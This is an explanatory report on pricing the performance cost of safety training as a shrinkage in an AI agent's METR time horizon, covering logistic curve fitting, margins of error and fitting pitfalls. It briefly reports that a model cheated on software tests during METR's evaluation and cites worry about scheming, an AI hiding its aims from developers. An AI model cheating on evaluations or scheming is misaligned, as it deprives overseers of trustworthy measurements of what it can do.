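# Measuring the capability cost of safety training as a change in the length of task an AI agent can complete

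## What is being priced, and why task length is a candidate unit

The capability cost of safety training is the task performance a model loses because its developer trained it to behave more safely, compared with the same model without that training. Measuring this cost matters most for AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and look things up to finish a job over many steps. The cost can be stated as a change in the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks before a change in training, but afterwards succeeds half the time only on 90-minute tasks. The capability cost is then a quarter of its original time horizon.

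Much of the interest in capability lost to safety training comes from worry about scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. Some proposals for making scheming less likely would change how developers train agents. For example, a developer might no longer reward an agent for results it reached by forbidden means, or might train it to stop and report when it cannot finish a job honestly. Here, "restriction" means any training change made for safety that may affect how well the agent does its tasks. A restriction might make the agent slightly less reliable at ordinary work, and a developer who suspects this will want to know how much less reliable before adopting the restriction.

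### Three alignment taxes

A common name for costs of this kind is "alignment tax". In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike uses the term for any additional cost of aligning an AI system and separates three types. A performance tax means that the more aligned model performs worse on some capability than the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release.

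A company can measure the last two largely from its own accounts and calendar. Leike, then at OpenAI, guessed that InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost between 5 and 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He recalled that the alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3 and three for later models. This report is about the performance tax, which is harder to quantify because someone must first choose a unit of performance.

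The size of the tax affects whether developers adopt a restriction at all. Leike argues that when several companies sell roughly equal models, customers who care about a capability will move to a competitor that has not weakened it for safety, and that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he grants that the products also differed in other ways. A company without rivals would still face some of this pressure, since a weaker model is worth less to its customers.

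The tolerable tax is far higher when a laboratory uses AI systems for its own alignment research, because that work has no customers to lose. Leike calculates that if the research would cost 1 percent of the next model's development budget, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to only 11 percent. So knowing that a restriction imposes a tax isn't enough to judge whether the tax is tolerable. Alignment training has also sometimes raised scores, so the tax may even be negative.

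Leike also proposed measuring the tax by how much extra computation the aligned model needs at the time of use to get from Z′ back to Z, instead of by lost benchmark points. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. This unit is very useful because it converts directly into money. However, it suits short questions better than long agent work, because it assumes that further attempts will recover what the model lost and that something can pick out the good attempt. Neither assumption is obviously true for a job that would take a person a day.

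### What benchmark points leave out

Researchers still usually report the drop in score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems typically scored by the percentage solved. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, found losses on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and removed most of those losses by mixing some of the original training data back in.

Such a drop is hard to interpret. A three-point fall from 97 to 94 percent doubles the number of failures, while one from 53 to 50 percent raises it by only about 6 percent. There is also no way to convert three points on a coding benchmark into points on a benchmark of exam questions. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, add that benchmarks often consist of artificial problems, that their makers often select problems because current models fail them, and that they saturate ever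 faster, so the best models soon score too near the top for the test to separate them. Saturation is a particular problem when measuring how a restriction affects ability, because if both versions of a model solve nearly everything, a real loss of ability can leave the score unchanged.

For agents, an ordinary score also doesn't reflect how long the tasks take. A restriction might do no harm on five-minute tasks but make the agent fail one in ten of the tasks that would take a person a day. On a benchmark made up mostly of short problems, the average would hardly change, and the developer would conclude that the restriction had almost no effect on capability.

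Sorting results by how long the tasks would take a person can reveal that loss. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) already does this for the company's internal agents. It puts their estimated success rate in October 2026 at 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

### How METR measures task length

The time horizon takes this idea further by reducing an agent's results across all task lengths to a single length. Kwa and colleagues developed it at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They first collected 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on the majority. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing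 a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, when the rules must be inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor, takes eight hours.

These lengths are based on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by people with about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. Where no usable attempts existed, the researchers estimated the length.

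Kwa and colleagues then ran each agent about eight times on each of the same tasks and marked every run as a pass or a failure. On tasks with graded scores, a run passed if it reached a threshold set to represent human performance. Agents pass less often on longer tasks, and a curve fitted to an agent's results gives the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50 percent (its 50% horizon) or 80 percent (its 80% horizon).

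Task length puts models that no single benchmark could compare on one scale. GPT-2, released in 2019, is at about two seconds. The newsletter Understanding AI compares that with roughly three hours for GPT-5, a factor of 5,400. Even a reader who has never seen a benchmark table has some idea of how much work three hours of programming is.

Three details affect what those hours mean.

- **Whose hours.** The people METR timed came to each task without background knowledge of it. When the researchers tried issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation keeps its current estimates, accordingly recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.
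- **What counts as one task.** It has to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially divide up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.
- **What "half the time" means.** It is an average over tasks that differ a good deal. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

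### A horizon is not a running time

The hours in a ten-hour horizon measure how long the task would take a person. Many readers think they measure how long the agent can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI".

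A change in horizon measures lost success and leaves out running costs. If a restriction cuts an agent's horizon from four hours to three, the agent fails more often on long tasks, but it may run for just as long as before. Another restriction might make an agent check everything twice and succeed just as often. That agent would cost more to run, but its horizon would stay the same unless the extra checking pushed it past the limits on time and text that METR sets for each run.

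A horizon also applies only to the kind of work on which it was measured. One of the measure's main authors reports, in a METR note on its limitations, that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. If a restriction's effect is measured on programming tasks, the result therefore applies only to programming.

### From tracking progress to pricing a restriction

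METR built the measure to track progress from one model to the next. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and with growth that fast, a sizeable error in any one model's horizon matters little. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the note on limitations, the slope of the trend mattered most, not the exact horizon of a particular model, and its author sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

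Using horizons to measure how much a restriction reduces capability requires detecting small differences in horizon. One would train the same model with and without the restriction, run both versions on the same tasks, and divide the restricted model's horizon by the unrestricted one's to get a horizon ratio. There appears to be no published pair of such horizons.

Some of the uncertainty would cancel when one horizon is divided by the other. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But both versions of the model would be tested on the same tasks with the same human times, so if every time were wrong by the same factor, both horizons would shift by that factor and their ratio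 would not change.

Chance variation between runs and sensitivity to the evaluation software do not cancel. When METR (2026) moved to a new evaluation system, it measured several unchanged models under both the old system and the new. On the original tasks, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, or 17 percent, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, or 34 percent (both percentages calculated from METR's figures). METR's statistical test detected a difference in task scores for o3 but not for Sonnet. On the enlarged set of 228 tasks, the gap for o3 was smaller, with a horizon of 116 minutes on one system and 119 on the other. Still, a developer who saw a 15 percent drop after adding a restriction would have to rule out chance variation and software effects before attributing the drop to the restriction.

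Equal proportional reductions in horizon may not reflect equal losses of ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. On that curve, a slight loss of ability can shorten a horizon in that range by a large fraction, but would shorten a five-hour horizon by a much smaller one. Reductions in horizon from two restrictions are thus easiest to compare when the models start with similar horizons.

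Like ordinary benchmarks, time horizon measurements have too few tasks hard enough to test the strongest agents. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which have measured human times, and METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. A November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

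Critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and the sample of people small and biased. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that forecasts built on METR's measure greatly overestimate how long a real research task AI can complete. A ratio of two horizons could still be right, because overstating both by the same factor leaves it unchanged. But it would be misleading if a restriction did more damage in messy work than in tidy, automatically graded tasks. For example, an agent trained to stop and ask when its instructions are unclear would lose little on tasks whose instructions are always clear.

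## How pass-or-fail runs become a 50 or 80 percent horizon

A horizon ratio divides one fitted number by another, so a quirk of the fitting can be mistaken for a loss of capability from safety training. METR's procedure starts from a table that lists, for each task, how long it takes a person and the share of the agent's runs that passed. The procedure then fits two numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon (H50) and a slope (β), which together determine the 80% horizon (H80).

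### The success curve

Kwa and colleagues assume that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, along an S-shaped curve called the logistic. The formula is simplest in log-odds. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an agent that passes 80 percent of the time has odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For a task that takes a person time t,

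log-odds of success = β × (ln H50 − ln t)

or, as a probability p,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln H50 − ln t)))

When a task is exactly as long as H50, the bracket is zero, the odds are 1, and the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. On shorter tasks the bracket is positive and the chance is higher. Because the formula uses the logarithm of length, going from one hour to two lowers the log-odds by as much as going from eight hours to sixteen. Beta determines the size of that drop. Each doubling of task length halves the odds of success if beta is 1, and cuts them by about a third if beta is 0.6.

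The method borrows from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Kwa and colleagues instead set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. This lets them fit each agent separately, so a new agent's results never change an old agent's horizon. The drawback is that the curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, although their difficulty varies.

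### Choosing the best-fitting curve

Any pair of values for H50 and beta gives a predicted chance of success on every task. METR chooses the pair that makes the agent's actual record of passes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note from March 2026, METR gives the quantity to maximise as a sum over all tasks of

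w × (S × ln p + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p))

where S is the share of runs the agent passed on that task, p is the curve's prediction and w is a weight.

Tasks are weighted because many of them resemble each other. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with one to 20 tasks in each. An agent that can construct a three-by-three crossword can probably construct a five-by-five one, so the second result adds little information. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR found that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10 percent.

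### The 80% horizon and a running example

To find the task length for any other success rate p, put ln(p / (1 − p)) on the left of the log-odds formula and solve for t:

ln t = ln H50 − (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

Taking exponentials gives the p horizon:

H_p = H50 × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

At 80 percent, (1 − p)/p is one quarter, so

H80 = H50 × (1/4)^(1/β)

The gap between the two horizons thus depends only on the slope of the curve. The steeper the curve, the shorter the range of task lengths over which the success rate falls from 80 to 50 percent.

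An agent with an H50 of 12 hours and a beta of 0.6 has an H80 of about 71 minutes, which is 12 hours multiplied by one quarter to the power of 1/0.6, or about 0.099. These values are close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR puts its H50 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its H80 of about 1 hour 10 minutes is calculated from the March note, which gives an adjusted H80 and the percentage by which the adjustment raised it. The beta of 0.6 is calculated from the ratio of the two horizons.

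The formula then gives these success rates for the example:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The curve is shallow, so the agent fails about one in eleven tasks that would take a person 15 minutes but passes more than a third of those that would take 30 hours. Its H50 is about ten times its H80. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six among the models they tested in 2025, which corresponds to a beta between about 0.77 and 1. Opus 4.6 may be less consistent than those models, but the fitting could also account for some of the difference.

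### How METR calculates the margin of error

METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how much a horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. The program draws task families at random from the real suite, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task, recalculates the weights and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons as the confidence interval.

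For Opus 4.6 that range is very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

An interval this wide mostly reflects what might happen with a different set of tasks. Two versions of one model would face the same set, so the width doesn't by itself rule out measuring a 10 or 20 percent loss. METR noted in its January 2026 announcement of the current suite that these intervals overstate the variation from run to run. Two models' intervals also can't simply be combined into an interval for the ratio of their horizons, because METR resamples separately for each model. A developer comparing two versions should draw the same families and tasks for both in every round of resampling, fit both curves, and record the ratio each time.

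### Two numbers for the whole curve

The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit an agent's results on short and long tasks independently, and a change in results at one length changes the whole curve. One of the measure's main authors warns, in a note on its limitations, that an agent's 80% horizon can fall if the agent gets better at tasks it rarely passes. The same author calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and would prefer a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks to fit one. METR hasn't used one, partly because the task suite is too small to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

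H80 can fall even when an agent improves. Suppose the suite contained only four-hour and 24-hour tasks. The agent in the running example passes 66 percent of the four-hour tasks and 40 percent of the 24-hour ones. If its pass rate on the 24-hour tasks rose to 45 percent and its rate on the four-hour tasks stayed the same, the curve through the two points would become flatter. H50 would rise from 12 hours to nearly 16, but H80 would fall from 71 minutes to 53.

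METR found a more troubling case using real data. When it counted every failed Opus 4.6 run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, H50 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. H80 almost doubled, to more than two hours.

The cause is the logarithm in the likelihood, which gives great weight to failures to which the curve gives a very low probability. A steeper curve than the running example's, with an H50 of 9 hours and a beta of 1, has an H80 of 2 hours 15 minutes, so it roughly matches the altered results. It predicts one failure in 541 runs of a one-minute task, whereas the running example's shallower curve predicts one in 53. A single failure on such a task lowers the log-likelihood by 6.3 under the steep curve and by 4.0 under the shallow one. A failure on a task at the 50% horizon lowers it by 0.7, so under the steep curve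 one failure on a one-minute task counts about as much as nine failures at the 50% horizon.

Very few such failures are enough to change the result. By the same arithmetic, one-minute tasks favour the shallow curve once the agent fails more than about one in 135 of them. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at a similar rate on trivial tasks, between one in 200 and one in 100.

A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the curve. Results on medium-length tasks hold the middle of the curve roughly in place, so when the predicted success rate falls on short tasks, it rises on long ones. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours that could keep the long end down. The curve then crosses 50 percent at a longer task length, which is H50. Among the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial fall in H50 when the short-task failures were removed, probably because its horizon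 is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

If safety training made a model as strong as Opus 4.6 refuse or bungle a few easy tasks, and changed nothing else, its fitted 50 percent horizon (H50) could go up, making the restriction look like a gain in capability. This is a serious problem for anyone using H50 to measure how much a restriction reduces capability.

### A penalty that flattened every curve

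Until 3 March 2026, METR's software made the curves too shallow because it subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularisation, to prevent extreme estimates when data are scarce. This one pulled every slope towards zero, which METR had no good reason to do, since a slope of zero would mean that task length makes no difference to success.

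The penalty lengthened the 50 percent horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. It flattens the curve around a point near the middle of the task lengths, which moves every 50 percent crossing further from that point. A strong model's crossing is above that point and moves towards longer tasks, while a weak model's is below it and moves towards shorter ones. The 80 percent horizons were too short for nearly all models.

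Correcting the mistake cut the H50 of recent models by up to 20 percent. The horizons that METR published in January 2026, including those from its comparison of two evaluation systems, predate the correction. The same mistake would distort a horizon ratio less, because it would shift both versions of a model in the same direction. It would cancel fully only if the restriction did not change the slope.

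### Eleven other ways to fit the same results

METR also tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve. Some keep the logistic shape but alter one feature. For example, one multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that success is never certain and failing an easy task affects the fit less, and another gives all models the same slope. Others use a different S-shape with thicker tails, or a Weibull curve from the statistics of survival times. Some fit the curve by minimizing squared errors, which greatly reduces the influence of surprising failures. Four assume no formula, and the simplest of these averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

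For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods give estimates of H50 that differ by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates of H80 that differ by about 2. The standard curve's estimates are near one end of each range. Across recent models, replacing the standard curve with a reasonable alternative can lower H50 by up to 35 percent and raise H80 by up to 100 percent. Estimates for other models generally change less than those for Opus 4.6.

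To compare how well the methods predict, METR held out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest of the model's results, and tested its predictions on the held-out family. Holding out single tasks instead would leave near-identical tasks in the data and make the test too easy. The logistic with one slope for all models had the lowest error on both measures. METR concludes that the noise in estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

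If all models share a slope, H80 is the same fraction of H50 for every model, so a restriction will appear to shorten both by the same percentage, whatever its real effect. A shared slope does remove the oddity in the short-task test, because an agent that passes more tasks then always gets a longer H50.

For Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives an H50 of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an H80 of about 1 hour 35 minutes (both calculated from METR's adjusted figures). The H50 is about five times the H80, which is within the range that Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025, unlike the tenfold gap in the running example. A few failures on easy tasks may therefore explain much of that larger gap.

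*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026), an independent, self-published project, refitted the data for 18 models with isotonic regression, which requires only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer. In cross-validation, its squared prediction error was 8 percent lower than the logistic's. When METR compared methods, isotonic regression was not among those it singled out as doing well. The two tests divided the data differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

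In the isotonic fits, where the two thresholds can move freely, H50 is about 1.4 times H80 for Gemini 3 Pro and more than 15 times H80 for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The ratios probably differ this much because each crossing depends on a few tasks near that length, not because the models differ so much in consistency. The logistic fit avoids such large swings in the ratio because it uses results from tasks of all lengths, which is also why easy tasks can distort it.

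### The critics' case against the logistic

The essay *How to game the METR plot*, which appeared with the first results for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, criticizes the curve more directly. Its main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's fit gave the model a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, although it passed almost 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours, which would suggest a horizon of more than an hour. The model failed all six tasks between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and those failures lowered the whole curve. Between 30 minutes and two hours, the curve was below the confidence intervals for the observed success rates.

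The essay also argues that a horizon may add little information to an ordinary benchmark score. Its author took each model's overall score, ignored which tasks the model had passed, and fitted a logistic with the slope fixed at 0.7. The resulting horizons still followed the familiar exponential trend. The author suspects that the logistic produces the trend almost automatically.

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied in the comments that the choice of curve doesn't explain the exponential trend. Fitting straight lines to the success rates also gave exponential growth, although some of the fits were very bad. The employee attributed the trend to the tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length while models' raw scores improved at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated success only from tasks of similar length, without fitting a formula, and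 found a similar trend with wider intervals. The essay's author then leaned towards accepting that the logistic curve made little difference to the trend.

The reply is convincing about progress over several years, when horizons grew by factors of hundreds or thousands. It doesn't resolve the problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon shifted visibly because of six tasks. Comparing two versions of a model depends on their individual horizons, so for that purpose the critics' example matters more than the defence of the trend.

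When the slope is fixed, maximum likelihood sets H50 so that the weighted number of passes the curve predicts equals the weighted number the agent achieved, regardless of which tasks it passed. If a restriction made an agent lose five passes on eight-hour tasks, its H50 would fall exactly as far as if it had lost five equally weighted passes on ten-minute tasks. If the slope can vary, the fit also depends on the weighted sum of the logarithms of the lengths of the tasks the agent passed. A fitted horizon therefore converts a score into hours, but a developer who wants to know which task lengths the losses came from still has to look at success rates for each band of lengths.

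### Errors in the human times

The task lengths are uncertain. METR compared repeated human attempts at the same tasks and concluded that 80 percent of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length. For lengths estimated by a researcher, the factor was four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but many long tasks have only an estimate.

Random errors like these distort the fit even if the time estimates are right on average. Some tasks are listed among the longest because someone overestimated how long they take, so an agent that passes them seems able to do longer work than it can. This inflates the H50 of the strongest models. Other tasks are listed at one hour but take four, and failures on them lower H80.

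METR estimated the effect in two ways. First it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the H50 of recent models by 10 to 15 percent. It then used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more random error to the task lengths, measures how the horizons change as the error grows, and extends that trend back to zero error. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6, with METR's adjusted horizons in the last two columns. The unadjusted horizons, except the 12-hour figure, are calculated from the adjusted ones and rounded.

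| Curve | H50 | H80 | H50, adjusted for noise | H80, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 15 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, slope shared by all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min |

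After the adjustment, the four curves give nearly the same H50, around seven to eight hours. The shared-slope fit barely changes, which is another reason to favour it. But the adjustment is very rough. When METR added about as much error as it believes the data already contain, the increase in H50 ranged from zero to 150 percent. This noise is the part of the analysis METR is least sure about.

Much of this distortion would cancel in the ratio of two horizons, but its effect on the slope would not. If noise makes the curve too shallow, the same drop in success rate looks like a larger drop in horizon.

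### Where the suite runs out

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. It checked this by leaving out the 34 tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, whose descriptions and solutions are public. H50 moved by 5 to 10 percent for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Its H80 also fell, from about 70 minutes to about 51 (calculated from METR's figures).

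Almost all of the difference came from five public tasks in machine learning research, each rated at eight hours. On one of them, which involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.6 passed every run and its predecessor Opus 4.5 passed none. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is just very good at optimisation problems like these. If so, five tasks that suit a model can add more than four hours to its horizon, and a restriction that affected this one kind of work could remove those hours.

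The shortage is worst among the longest tasks. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model fails in order to set an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

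Horizons at very high success rates are impractical to measure. METR estimates in its note on limitations that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in every band of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1 percent, because if 2 percent were broken, no model could score above 98 percent and every 99% horizon would be zero. The thresholds in use are therefore 50 and 80 percent, although many employers would want much higher reliability before handing over a job.

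Models released since then have been even harder to measure with the suite. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments to rate.

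In November 2026 METR published the update with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) accompanies it with appendices on estimating task difficulty and on diagnostics for time horizons. The update also includes work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The running example takes its 12-hour horizon and slope of 0.6 from the earlier suite's curve, as METR corrected it in March. A fit to the new tasks could change both.

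## Converting a drop in success into a shorter horizon

The two versions of the model must differ only in the restriction for the horizon ratio to measure its effect alone. They start from the same base model and get the same further training apart from the restriction. They also attempt the tasks with the same agent software and token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during a run.

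Both versions of the model have to run in the same agent software. Kwa and colleagues define an agent as a model together with its scaffold, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results, so a better scaffold could hide a real loss in the model's capability. The token budget matters because a restriction that makes a model write more can push it past the limit on long tasks, and those runs count as failures. A developer who would pay for the extra tokens in practice should raise the budget for both versions and report the added expense separately.

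Training also involves chance, so training the same model twice with the same method but different random seeds will give slightly different results. Training each version several times would show how much of the gap comes from the restriction, but few developers could afford that for a large model.

### The horizon ratio and doublings lost

Both horizons in the ratio must use the same success threshold. A ratio of 0.82 means the restriction shortened the horizon by 18 percent.

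The base-2 logarithm of the ratio expresses the same loss in doublings. Halving the horizon is a loss of one doubling, and a ratio of 0.82 is a loss of 0.29 doublings. Losses in doublings can be added when restrictions don't interact, so two restrictions that each leave 82 percent of the horizon together leave 67 percent, a loss of 0.58 doublings. Doublings also make it easy to compare a loss with the pace at which horizons grow.

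The logistic curve links this ratio to success rates. Suppose the restriction moves the curve without changing its slope. For a task that takes a person time t,

log-odds before = β × (ln H50 before − ln t)

log-odds after = β × (ln H50 after − ln t)

Subtracting the first line from the second removes t:

change in log-odds = β × ln(horizon ratio)

and therefore

ln(horizon ratio) = change in log-odds / β

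In the running example, an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a beta of 0.6. If a restriction lowers its success on 12-hour tasks from 50 to 47 percent, the odds fall from 1 to 0.47/0.53, or 0.887, and the log-odds change by −0.120. Dividing that by 0.6 gives −0.200, and e^−0.200 is 0.82, so the horizon shrinks by 18 percent, to about 9 hours 49 minutes. With a beta of 1, the same three-point drop would shorten the horizon by only 11 percent, to about 10 hours 38 minutes, a loss of 0.17 doublings. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real restriction.

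Because t drops out, the formula assumes that the log-odds fall by the same amount on tasks of every length. In the example with a beta of 0.6, success would fall from 82 to 80 percent on one-hour tasks and from 91 to 90 percent on 15-minute tasks. The 80% horizon would also shrink by 18 percent, from 71 minutes to 58. A developer can test the assumption by calculating the change in log-odds separately for short, medium and long tasks. If the changes differ by more than chance would explain, the slope has probably changed too, and the 50% and 80% horizons will shrink by different percentages.

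A three-point drop doesn't always cost the same share of the horizon, even on one curve. The formula gives these losses for three starting points:

| Success rate before and after | Change in log-odds | Horizon lost, beta 0.6 | Horizon lost, beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 47% | −0.12 | 18% | 11% |
| 80% to 77% | −0.18 | 26% | 16% |
| 97% to 94% | −0.72 | 70% | 52% |

The last row shows such a large drop in horizon because failures double. It is also the least reliable row, because an agent that starts refusing a few easy tasks could fall from 97 to 94 percent success on them while its results on long tasks hardly change. The formula would then greatly exaggerate the loss. The conversion is most reliable when the success rates come from tasks close in length to the horizon being estimated.

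### Why a shallow curve makes small losses look large

On a shallow curve, success changes slowly with task length, so an agent that has lost three percentage points needs much shorter tasks to return to a 50 percent success rate. On a steep curve, slightly shorter tasks are enough.

When the success rate is near 50 percent, each percentage point lost lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.04, which shortens the horizon by roughly 4/β percent. That is nearly 7 percent per point when β is 0.6, and 4 percent when β is 1.

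*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the horizon as an unbounded measure obtained by transforming the error rate, which cannot exceed 100 percent. The same loss can therefore seem mild in percentage points and alarming in hours.

Dividing by a small beta enlarges the measurement error along with the estimate, so a shallow curve doesn't make a restriction's effect any easier to detect. Suppose a developer measures a drop of three points from a 50 percent success rate, but can only say that the true drop is between one and five points. The lost share of the horizon is then between 6 and 28 percent if beta is 0.6, and between 28 and 81 percent if beta is 0.12.

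Beta is an estimate, and the same drop in success can convert to a different change in horizon depending on which curve is fitted. METR's fit with one slope for all models implies a beta of about 0.83 for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that the running example resembles. With that slope, a drop from 50 to 47 percent would shorten the horizon by 13 percent instead of 18.

### The price depends on the tasks

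Slopes differ far more between kinds of work than between METR's fits. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, estimated slopes for ordinary office and service jobs. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what workers do, wrote realistic examples of each with the help of a language model, and had 41 language models respond. People with experience in the occupation rated the responses from 1 to 9 and estimated how long each task would take. A response counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without edits.

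In Mertens and colleagues' data, 60 percent of responses succeeded across all models and tasks, and success hardly fell as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points from the 60 percent average. They used base-10 logarithms, so their slopes must be divided by 2.303 to match the beta in the formula above. This gives a beta of about 0.12, a fifth of the running example's. With that slope, a drop in success from 50 to 47 percent would cut the horizon by 64 percent, or about one and a half doublings. Using 0.27 without converting it would give a cut of only 36 percent.

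The slopes also varied between job families. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published slopes, and the first row shows the running example for comparison.

| Kind of work | Fall in log-odds per tenfold length | Beta | Horizon lost when success falls from 50% to 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (METR's tasks) | 1.38 | 0.60 | 18% |
| Personal care and service | 0.39 | 0.17 | 51% |
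| Computer and mathematical | 0.29 | 0.13 | 61% |
| Business and financial operations | 0.18 | 0.08 | 78% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.14 | 0.06 | 86% |

Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero in 11 of the 22 job families, including legal work and most health care. The conversion fails for such work. If success doesn't depend on task length, shortening the task won't restore a weakened model's old success rate, and the formula divides by a slope close to zero.

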